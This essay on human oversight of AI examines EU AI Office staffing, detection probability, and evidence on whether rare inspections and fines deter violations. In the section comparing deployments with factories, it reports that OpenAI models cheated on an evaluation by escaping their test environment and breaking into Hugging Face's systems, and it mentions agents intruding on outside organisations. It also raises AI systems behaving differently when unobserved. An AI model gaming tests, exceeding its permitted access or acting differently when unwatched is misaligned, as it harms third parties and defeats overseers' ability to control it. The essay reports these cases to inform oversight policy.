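# Human oversight capacity when a few monitors face many AI deployments

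## Who watches AI systems in use, and how few they are

Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI systems do in use and can correct, restrict or stop them. Organisations now run AI systems in far more places than anyone can watch. On 2 August 2026, the European Union began to enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many tasks and underlie most current AI products. The two Brussels units responsible for this enforcement had 71 staff between them, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a report by the Cypriot news outlet Politis. They oversee a market of 27 countries and about 450 million people.

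A deployment is one AI system in use in a particular place, with its own tools, permissions and users. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank that runs the model behind its customer chat. Many deployments are now agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row with no person involved in between. A monitor is any person or program that checks what these systems do.

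The human monitors fall into three groups. One is the public regulator, which enforces a law from outside by asking companies for documents, testing their models and, if necessary, imposing penalties. Its staff seldom see a deployment in operation.

Monitoring teams at the large developers look for misuse and misbehaviour in traffic through their company's own models. They can read transcripts, which record what an agent saw, reasoned and did in one task, and they can suspend a customer's account the same day. No regulator sees as much. But these teams work for the companies whose products they check, and they see little or nothing when a customer runs a downloadable model on its own machines or has a contract under which the developer keeps no records.

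The people who monitor AI most closely are those who supervise agents at work, such as a programmer running several coding agents at once or an insurance clerk who approves the payments an agent proposes. They know the task and can refuse a step before it takes effect. But they usually have other work too, and each added agent takes up more of their attention. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, to give someone this role. Politis notes that the EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

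### The EU AI Office in August 2026

Regulators are the easiest of these monitors to count, because they answer to parliaments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, "over 40" of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission lists six units in the office, including one for excellence in AI and robotics, but only two enforce the EU's AI Act. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, examines how the developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

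Five days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the safety unit had 36 people, which would leave about 35 of the 71 for compliance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a late-September New York Times report that again put the safety unit at about 40. Departures, new hires or a different way of counting seconded staff could explain the difference, and the unit is small on any of these counts.

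More staff are to come, but reports differ on how many. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), written for the Associated Press, gives "an additional 38 people", while the European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), gives approximately 40. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act and estimated, in an accompanying financial statement circulated by the Council of the EU, that the new enforcement tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 38 of them new and 15 filled through redeployment. The two numbers probably describe the same posts, and the recruiters appear to have rounded the budgeted 38 to 40.

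According to the notice, the Commission hopes to hire the newcomers as contract agents over the course of 2027, later than McNeil's wording suggests. Their initial contracts will last one year, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment depending on the budget. Applications closed only on 8 September 2026. The recruits will also have new work to do, rather than simply relieving the existing 71. The amendments widened the office's remit to AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and the Commission estimates that this extra work requires the 53 posts. If the office fills every post, it will have about 110 enforcers at the end of 2027, against the 160 by 2030 that the research group Pour Demain recommends, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.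 A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, but only in an advisory role, and it had met just once when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) appeared.

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the office can require documents and information from a developer, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market and impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. McNeil adds a right to interview company staff during investigations. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers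 as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The office began formally using the powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than its title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause, had to answer additional questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. The questions concerned safety, security and how the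 companies train their models, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also lists copyright.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, whose agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations that summer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the incident blog Bot Mutiny, relays this from Euronews. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, is that the Act generally does not cover testing before a model's release. Virkkunen said the requests asked, among other things, how the companies monitor people's use of their models. A regulator with seventy-one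 people cannot read a large developer's transcripts itself, so it has little choice but to ask the developer's monitoring team how it reads them.

The office cannot oversee much of what deployers do. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from one company and the tool runs on another company's model, the hospital comes under a national authority, and many of those authorities were late. According to a European Parliament briefing, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

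### An older shortage

Inspectorates, the public bodies that check whether firms obey rules by visiting or examining some of them, have long worked with such ratios. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 provided for four inspectors to cover all the country's textile mills. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the United States, has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, OSHA and its state-level partners can visit less than 1 percent of them a year, so even in strict rotation each workplace would be inspected less than once a century.

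OSHA's position is normal for a regulator, and few people conclude from it that safety law is ineffective. But an inspectorate in this position cannot catch most violations, so it has to rely on its choice of which firms to inspect and on how those inspections affect firms it never visits.

### Coverage and detection probability

Coverage and detection probability make these situations comparable. Coverage is the share of deployments, firms or transcripts that monitors examine in a given period. Detection probability is the chance that they find a given violation. It equals coverage multiplied by the chance that monitors notice a violation when they examine the place where it occurred.

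Suppose a developer has 10 reviewers who can each examine 40 cases a day, and its service handles 1 million cases a day. The team examines 400 of them, so coverage is 0.04 percent. If reviewers notice half of the violations in the cases they examine, the detection probability is 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If one case in a thousand contains a violation, the service produces 1,000 violations a day and the team finds about one every five days.

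| Reviewers | Share of violations a reviewer notices | Coverage | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.04% | 0.036% |
| 71 | 50% | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| 250 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If reviewers noticed 90 percent instead of half of the violations in the cases they read, the team would catch proportionally more, but still only about 1 in 2,800 of all violations. If everyone in the two EU units read only cases from this one service, they would still cover less than a third of one percent. The developer would need 250 reviewers to cover 1 percent, a level OSHA does not reach. Reading every case would take 25,000 people, and if they noticed only half of the violations, the other half would still get through.

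The team is more likely to catch a deployment that breaks the rules repeatedly. If the team draws its cases at random, the chance of catching a deployment at least once in *n* violations is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^*n*, which passes one half at about 3,500 violations. A deployment that breaks the rules ten times a day would therefore run for nearly a year before the team had an even chance of catching it. That delay may be tolerable if each violation does little harm, but the chance of catching a single violation with grave consequences is still 1 in 5,000.

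A coverage figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in its first three weeks, and its 71 staff amount to about two people per company. Its coverage of developers may be close to complete, far better than OSHA's, but its coverage of deployments must be tiny, and its coverage of transcripts is practically nil.

### How deployments differ from factories

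Workplace inspection is only a partial comparison, because a factory takes years to build and has an address, while a deployer can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon and shut them down by evening. Coverage can therefore collapse even if no reviewers leave. Regulators also cannot readily say how many systems there are to cover. The financial statement for the 2025 amendments lists the number of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision as an indicator to track in the years ahead.

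AI agents can also cause harm too quickly for periodic inspection to prevent it. Dangerous conditions in a workshop tend to last, so an inspector may find a saw without a guard before anyone is hurt. But an agent can delete a database or send a payment in seconds, and a reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning is too late to prevent the harm. The summer's incidents were also too fast for later review. Stan recounts that two OpenAI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation, left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Only a monitor that acts while the agent is running, or a limit on what the agent can reach, could have stopped them.

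AI monitors can have much better records to work from than OSHA inspectors do. A workshop keeps little trace of how people worked on a past day, while software can log every step an agent takes. With those logs, a reviewer can pick any case from any day or draw a random sample, without travelling or giving notice. But developers and deployers hold the logs, so a public body has to ask for them and relies on those companies to keep them and hand them over.

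Finally, each of OSHA's 8 million workplaces has its own hazards, whereas thousands of AI deployments may run on one model. A flaw in that model can appear in all of them at once, which makes the flaw more dangerous but also more useful to find. Inspecting the shared model once is therefore more appealing than inspecting its many uses. However, the same model may draft letters in one office and move money in another, and the harm it can do depends on the tools and permissions the deployer has given it.

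### Five views and three questions

Participants in the debate over sparse oversight agree that people will not read everything, but they hold five views on what to do instead. The first is that rare inspections are enough if backed by penalties, since firms that fear a costly visit will behave without one. The second is that the few inspections should go where the predicted harm, or the predicted benefit of a visit, is greatest. The third is to rely on sources outside the inspectorate: independent auditors, mandatory incident reports, and complaints from users and employees. The fourth is to have AI systems review every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to people. The fifth is that the ratio of reviewers to deployments is itself the problem, so society needs either more reviewers or fewer deployments. An agency can combine several of these approaches, but it must divide its staff time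 among them.

Which mixture makes sense depends on whether three assumptions in the worked example above hold. The first is that reviewers have the same one-half chance of noticing a violation in their fortieth case of the day as in their first, though their judgment may get worse as the volume grows. The second is that the team could examine any of the million cases, but monitors may be unable to see some deployments that matter, such as those on private machines or run by deployers who want to avoid scrutiny. The third is that the 400 cases under review are a fair sample of the other 999,600, which is true only if firms, users and the AI systems themselves behave the same when nobody is watching.

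## The case for rare inspections backed by penalties

Supporters of the first view accept that an inspectorate will miss most violations, but argue that it can still get firms to comply if every firm expects a violation to cost more than it saves. The inspectorate examines a few firms, punishes the violators it finds, and makes sure other firms hear about the penalties. A regulator with 71 staff then does not need to read a developer's transcripts every day, because the developer's own managers, worried about a penalty, will have someone read them.

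Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the party inspected, and general deterrence is the effect on others who hear of it. When inspections cover less than 1 percent of sites, as OSHA's do, the case for them depends almost entirely on general deterrence.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the argument its usual form in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a firm saves *g* by breaking a rule, for example by skipping a safety test, and the regulator finds the violation with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. The firm's expected gain from breaking the rule is *g* − *pF*. If it cares only about expected money, it complies when *pF* ≥ *g*, so the penalty must be at least *g*/*p*.

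The required penalty therefore doubles when the chance of detection halves. The table shows the penalty required for a gain of €1 million and the largest gain that the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models could deter. That fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed to deter a €1 million gain | Largest gain the maximum fine deters, turnover up to €500 million | Largest gain the maximum fine deters, turnover of €10 billion |
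|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 million | €1.5 million | €30 million |
| 1% | €100 million | €150,000 | €3 million |
| 0.1% | €1 billion | €15,000 | €300,000 |

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones, so it reaches €1 billion only when turnover exceeds €33 billion. The ten reviewers in the earlier example have a 0.02 percent chance of detecting a violation, so the fine would have to be €5 billion to deter a violation that gains a company €1 million.

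The row that applies depends on the duty. The AI Office can easily check whether about thirty developers have produced the documents the Act requires, such as a copyright policy and a summary of training data, so detection is close to certain, and the maximum fine is ample. A developer that quietly weakens its monitoring of customers' agents is much harder to catch. One partial remedy is to punish developers for false answers as well as for the original fault. Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer may face a fine simply for failing to give accurate information or the required access to a model.

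The probability of detection and the size of the penalty affect the firm's choice only through their product. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) show this in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a theoretical paper on people who try to fool automated scoring. In their running example, a loan applicant can either earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses a further 2. At a 5 percent detection probability, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40 percent, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Faking saves 0.4 before any penalty, so by Becker's condition the lender needs a detection probability of 0.4 / 2, or 20 percent.

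Applicants and firms differ in what they stand to gain or lose by cheating, so a given audit rate deters only some of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that even the best audit policy possible with limited resources can still leave some cheating, so finding violators does not by itself prove that rare audits have failed.

Some legislators tie the fine to the violation instead of the violator's size. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) give two examples in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. China's export control authority fines an unlicensed exporter five to ten times the illicit turnover, and Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay it plus a fee of up to $100. A tenfold fine would deter an exporter with a 10 percent chance of being caught, even if the whole turnover were profit and however large the sale. The AI Act's maximum fine rises with the developer's turnover, so it is weakest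 against a small company with a lot to gain.

All of this concerns firms and the people who run them. Whether a penalty or the prospect of an audit can deter an AI model is a separate question.

### Why a larger fine may change nothing

Becker's condition assumes a fixed detection probability. In practice, an inspectorate chooses how often to inspect, and if it resets that rate each year, a larger fine may not reduce violations. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

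Suppose an inspection costs the inspectorate €20,000 and always finds a violation in time to prevent harm. An undetected violation does €200,000 of harm, which the inspectorate counts as its own loss. The firm saves €100,000 by violating and pays a €1 million fine if caught. Each cell of the table gives the inspectorate's result first and the firm's second, in thousands of euros.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
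|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate inspects | −20, 0 | −20, −900 |
| Inspectorate does not inspect | 0, 0 | −200, +100 |

No cell is stable. If the firm is sure to comply, the inspectorate saves money by not inspecting. The firm then does better by violating, which makes an inspection worthwhile, and once inspections are certain the firm complies again. The game reaches equilibrium only when each side is unpredictable and neither can gain by changing how often it inspects or violates. The firm is indifferent between complying and violating when the inspection probability is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. The inspectorate is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the €20,000 cost of a visit equals €200,000 times the probability of a violation, so firms violate 10 percent of the time.

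If the fine doubles to €2 million, the firm is indifferent between complying and violating at an inspection probability of 5 percent, so the inspectorate halves its visits. The violation rate stays at 10 percent because it depends only on the cost of a visit and the harm a visit prevents, and neither has changed. The inspectorate spends €1,000 less per firm on visits, but harm from undetected violations rises by the same amount. Halving the cost of a visit would halve the violation rate. Letting the inspectorate keep the fines would also lower the rate, but it would give the inspectorate a reason to report violations that did not happen.

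The inspectorate can avoid this problem if it can announce a random inspection rate and keep to it. At a rate just above 10 percent, every firm in the example complies. The combined cost of inspections and harm falls from €20,000 per firm without the commitment to about €2,000. A larger fine now helps too, because it allows the inspectorate to promise a lower rate. This agrees with Das and colleagues' proof that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help when the auditor commits in advance.

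The hard part is keeping the promise to inspect, because once firms comply, inspectors find nothing, and whoever sets the budget will ask what they are for. A law can keep the inspection rate up. A 1993 mandate required California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, to conduct some inspections at random, according to *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012), a Harvard Business School press release. But the law can also restrict how regulators inspect. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) describes American water pollution rules under which regulators had to visit every major plant at least once a year but could not choose plants purely at random. A Supreme Court ruling required them to select plants by neutral criteria such as location and time since the last visit, and they had to discuss the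 inspection plan with the plant's managers beforehand.

Notice of that kind would do less damage in AI oversight, as long as reviewers draw their cases from logs of past work.

### Repeated audits

Suppose auditors examine *m* of a company's *n* deployments, chosen at random in each audit cycle, and have probability *d* of noticing a violation in a deployment they examine. Over *c* cycles, the chance of catching a deployment that violates throughout is 1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*. With 20 deployments, 8 audits per cycle and *d* = 0.8, the chance is 32 percent in one cycle and about 69 percent in three.

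How far this lowers the necessary penalty depends on whether the company gains once or in every cycle. If it saves money once, by never building a safeguard, a penalty of 1.5 times the saving is enough over three cycles, compared with 3.1 times after a single cycle. If it saves the same amount again in every cycle, the gain accumulates along with the risk, so the penalty must still be 3.1 times one cycle's saving, no matter how many cycles follow.

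The formula also assumes that an auditor who misses a violation once is just as likely to catch it next time. If a fifth of violations are of a kind that these auditors never recognise, the chance of detection over three cycles falls to 63 percent and can never exceed 80 percent. Auditing 8 deployments out of 20 is also generous coverage. At 1 percent coverage, the same auditors would catch the violating deployment within three cycles about 2 percent of the time.

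### Evidence from inspected workplaces

The best-known evidence on specific deterrence comes from random workplace safety inspections in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

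Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the inspection with that fall. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee later that year about a second problem, which is that inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims, which inspections do not affect in this way. Anyone who judges AI oversight by the number of incidents companies report will have the same problem.

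The study is slightly weaker than its title suggests. A US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they built their own comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, but some unmeasured difference between them could still explain part of the result.

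Levine told the subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. That is impressive for a single visit, but the gains are far too small for safety to depend on visits alone. If inspections at 1 percent coverage cut injuries by 9.4 percent at the workplaces inspected and did nothing elsewhere, a year of inspections would reduce all injuries by about a tenth of 1 percent. Five years of such gains would total only half a percent. The argument for rare inspections depends on how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces, which Levine explicitly said the method does not measure.

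### Evidence from firms that nobody visited

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) measured how publicising penalties at one workplace affected others nearby. In 2009 OSHA began to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so firms could not aim just below them. Workplaces just above and just below a cutoff were therefore much alike, except that OSHA publicised only the penalties of those above it. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of each group.

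After a press release, violations at these neighbours fell by 73 percent, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) cites an earlier estimate that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. News of a neighbour's penalty thus had a larger effect than an inspection. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft put the number at "at least 40", and because the figure changed fivefold between versions, it is better taken to mean many inspections than a precise number.

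OSHA learns about violations only at workplaces it inspects, and Johnson acknowledges in the paper's online appendix that a press release might itself alter who gets inspected. As a check, the draft includes results for inspections that follow a death or several hospitalisations, which do not depend on OSHA's choice of targets in the same way. These also became rarer near the publicised workplaces.

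Becker's condition explains only part of the result. Johnson found improvement at neighbouring workplaces where labour unions were strong, but none where they were weak. If managers had mainly feared OSHA's fines, they should have reacted in both places. It seems that workers used the news to demand safer conditions and that employers acted to avoid a costly dispute. The AI Office could publicise its findings just as cheaply, but the effect would depend on whether customers or employees could punish a developer for a bad report. Publicity is also easy to end. The Trump administration discontinued the press-release policy in 2017, according to a commentary in Insurance Journal, *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

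The main evidence on whether fines deter firms other than the one fined is Shimshack and Ward's study of 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills committed 423 recorded violations of their limits for two common water pollutants, and regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of this drop came from a change in the regulator's reputation, and other mills responded to that change nearly as strongly as the fined mill did. The reputational effect shrank to about 27 percent in the second year, so a regulator has to keep fining to maintain deterrence. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

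Regulators do not impose fines at random, and a state that starts imposing them may also be getting tougher in other ways. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for the mills' history and for differences between states, and a crude comparison of years with and without a recent fine gives a similar drop of 62 percent. The size of the effect is still less certain than it would be in an experiment.

A more important caution for applying this to AI is that the mills were closely monitored. Each had to measure its own discharges and report them every month, and employees who falsified the figures risked prison. Inspectors also came about once a year. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs that mills reported lower emissions when no inspector was present and found none. Regulators therefore knew about most violations but rarely punished them. This supports requiring AI developers and deployers to keep and submit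 records, with severe penalties for falsifying them and occasional fines for the violations they reveal. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator can do without the records.

### What happened when the audit rate rose

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when a regulator raises its coverage, which the three American studies do not show. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4 percent of such projects. Olken arranged for a randomly chosen group of villages to learn, before construction began, that auditors would certainly examine theirs and would read the results aloud at a village meeting.

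To estimate how much money went missing, Olken sent separate teams of engineers to dig samples from each finished road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Even honest construction loses some material, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure normal losses. Missing spending averaged 27.7 percent of the cost in villages with the usual 4 percent audit risk, and 19.2 percent in villages that expected to be audited for certain. The engineers did their work before the final round of audits, so the threat of an audit seems to have reduced the missing spending, rather than any corrections the auditors made.

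Auditing every village was worth the money, since an audit cost $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468 per village. But a striking amount was still missing when the chance of an audit was 100 percent. Auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of villages, but most of these were procedural faults, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and auditors seldom had evidence that could support a prosecution. In the terms of Becker's condition, coverage had reached 100 percent while the chance of a serious penalty stayed low. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

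Officials also shifted toward giving more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. An AI regulator that examines documents should likewise expect to make many procedural findings and to see some misconduct shift to areas the documents do not cover.

Olken suggests that an audit rate of 25 or 50 percent might have achieved most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. The experiment compared only 4 percent with 100 percent, so this is a guess. Even if it is right, no inspectorate could audit anywhere near 25 percent of AI deployments, and at the 4 percent rate more than a quarter of the money went missing.

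### Harrington's puzzle

The paper mills are a puzzle for Becker's condition. Spread over all 423 violations, the 24 fines come to about $2,700 per violation, which looks small next to the cost of running a treatment plant properly. Yet in an average month about 98 percent of the mills were within their limits. The economist Winston Harrington drew attention to this pattern in 1988. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the puzzle, states that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, that the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, and that firms nevertheless comply much of the time.

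Harrington's answer was that regulators treat firms according to their record. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes the model, in which firms move between two groups that differ in how often inspectors come and how large the fines are. A firm in the strict group has a reason to comply beyond avoiding this year's fine, because complying can move it to the lenient group.

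Suppose compliance costs a firm €100,000 a year and the law caps fines at €200,000. Firms on an ordinary list have a 10 percent chance of a visit. If inspectors find a violation, they move the firm to a strict list without fining it. Firms on the strict list have a 40 percent chance of a visit, and violators there pay the full €200,000. A firm on the strict list returns to the ordinary list if inspectors find it in compliance.

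For a firm on the strict list, a violation carries an expected fine of 0.4 × €200,000 = €80,000. That is less than the cost of compliance, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would violate. But a firm that complies has a 40 percent chance of getting off the list. If it values each future year at 90 percent of the year before, being on the list is about €182,000 worse than being off it. The chance of release next year is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.9 × €182,000, or about €65,000. Violating now costs the firm about €145,000 in all, which is more than the cost of compliance, so it complies.

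In the long run, a fifth of the firms are on the strict list, and the inspectorate visits 16 percent of all firms a year. If it spread these visits evenly, the expected fine would be €32,000 and no firm would comply. With two lists, the same number of visits gets the firms on the strict list to comply, but those on the ordinary list continue to violate. Only one firm in five therefore complies in this example, far below 98 percent.

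Later work has further weakened Harrington's explanation. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result depends heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and have known compliance costs, and may not hold without it. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory version of the game, compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. The evidence from the mills does not fit Harrington's explanation well either. If firms mainly feared being put on the strict list, a mill that had just been fined should have improved more than its neighbours, but Shimshack and Ward found no reliable difference. Part of the answer may be that a fine harms a firm beyond the sum it pays, through bad publicity and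 a worse relationship with the regulator.

Extra scrutiny for past offenders is still an inexpensive policy, and it suits the large AI developers, which are few and cannot change their identity. It works less well for deployers, because a small company on a strict list could close one service and open another under a new name.

### Capped, late and unpayable fines

The most obvious objection is that fines are capped. As the table above shows, when detection is rare, the AI Act's maximum fine deters only violations that bring small gains. Defenders can reply that developers stand to lose more than the fine. If the AI Office has a model withdrawn from the European market for a year, a developer that earns a fifth of its turnover there loses almost seven times the maximum fine in revenue. But the more drastic a penalty is, the less firms may believe that a regulator will use it, especially if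 the regulator prefers to start with dialogue. The evidence from the mills suggests that a modest fine can deter more than a large one if regulators are known to impose it.

Delay also weakens a penalty. Shimshack and Ward found that regulators took more than five months on average to fine a mill. That delay hardly matters to a company that expects to be in the same business for decades, but it matters more to an AI start-up that needs to impress investors this year. If the start-up's managers discount the future at 30 percent a year, a fine that arrives after three years of investigation and appeals counts for less than half its nominal value. If they also see an even chance that the company will have failed by then, the fine counts for less than a quarter. The AI Act adds further delay by generally giving developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

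Fines also cannot take more from a small firm than it has. For a deployer with assets of €2 million, a maximum fine of €15 million is no more of a deterrent than one of €2 million, and at a detection probability of 1 percent either fine deters only violations that would gain the firm less than €20,000. The regulator can instead raise the detection probability or rely on penalties that work even when the firm has little money. Developers can already impose one such penalty by suspending a deployer's account, which takes away a system the deployer's business may depend on. This works only if the deployer reaches the model through the developer and the developer is willing to lose a customer.

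Relying on severe penalties also makes mistaken findings more harmful. Under Becker's condition, a 50 percent chance of a €2 million fine is equivalent to a 0.1 percent chance of a €1 billion fine, and the second takes far fewer inspectors. But a mistaken finding would cost an innocent firm €2 million in the first case and could end its business in the second. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an auditor who does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer lighter penalties and more detection. A regulator that takes the risk of mistaken findings seriously will therefore want more detection than Becker's condition requires, and with a fixed number of inspectors it can get more only by choosing better where to send them.

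## The case for inspecting where the risk is highest

Risk-based targeting means choosing sites to inspect by predicted harm, or by the predicted benefit of an inspection, instead of at random. Its supporters argue that better choices are worth as much as more staff and cost far less. For example, an inspectorate that finds a serious violation on one visit in ten could double its findings by doubling its staff, or by choosing sites well enough that the same staff find one on two visits in ten. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, written for The Regulatory Review by three researchers who studied OSHA, adds that the agency may never get more staff. People have complained for decades that OSHA has too few inspectors, and a Republican proposal would have cut its budget by 15 percent.

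Regulators are starting to target inspections by risk. England's Environment Agency is moving away from inspections at fixed intervals, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). The agency plans to use machine learning to find anomalies in the returns that waste companies file, and economic data to spot firms whose insolvency could leave pollution behind.

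### Harm, benefit and findings

Where inspectors go can depend on what "highest risk" means. Under a harm rule, they go where they expect the most harm. Under a benefit rule, they go where a visit would prevent the most harm. Many agencies follow a findings rule and go where they are most likely to find a violation. Three invented workplaces show how these rules can lead to different choices.

| Workplace | Chance of finding a violation | Serious injuries expected in a year | Share a visit would prevent | Injuries prevented |
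|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 60% | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Warehouse | 70% | 8 | 25% | 2 |
| Bakery | 95% | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |

Under the harm rule, inspectors visit the foundry, where the work is dangerous but managers have already made the cheap improvements. Under the benefit rule, they visit the warehouse, where nobody has checked the racking for years and a visit would get it fixed. Under the findings rule, they visit the bakery, because its paperwork is always out of date. An inspectorate that measures its success by the share of visits that find a problem will make many visits like the one to the bakery. Conversable Economist describes the same pattern at the US tax agency, which audits many low-income recipients of a tax credit because their errors are easy to prove, although little money is at stake.

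The benefit rule is the right one for preventing harm, but it is the hardest to apply because an agency cannot observe what would have happened at an inspected site without the inspection. It can count only last year's injuries and the violations its inspectors find. It has to estimate the effect of an inspection by comparing inspected sites with similar ones that were not inspected, and the comparison is most trustworthy when the agency chose at random which sites to inspect.

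### OSHA's lottery

OSHA ran such a lottery for years because it could not visit every workplace on its list. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lottery to measure what inspections achieve and what better targeting could add.

The programme, called Site-Specific Targeting, ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, it entered the number of workplaces it could visit, and software picked that many at random. Johnson and colleagues used the lists for 2001 to 2010 to compare 6,977 cases in which the software had picked a workplace with 9,164 in which it had not.

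They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone away from work) over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. The earlier California trial found a similar fall of 9.4 percent. Conversable Economist quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection has a social benefit of about $125,000, some 35 times its cost.

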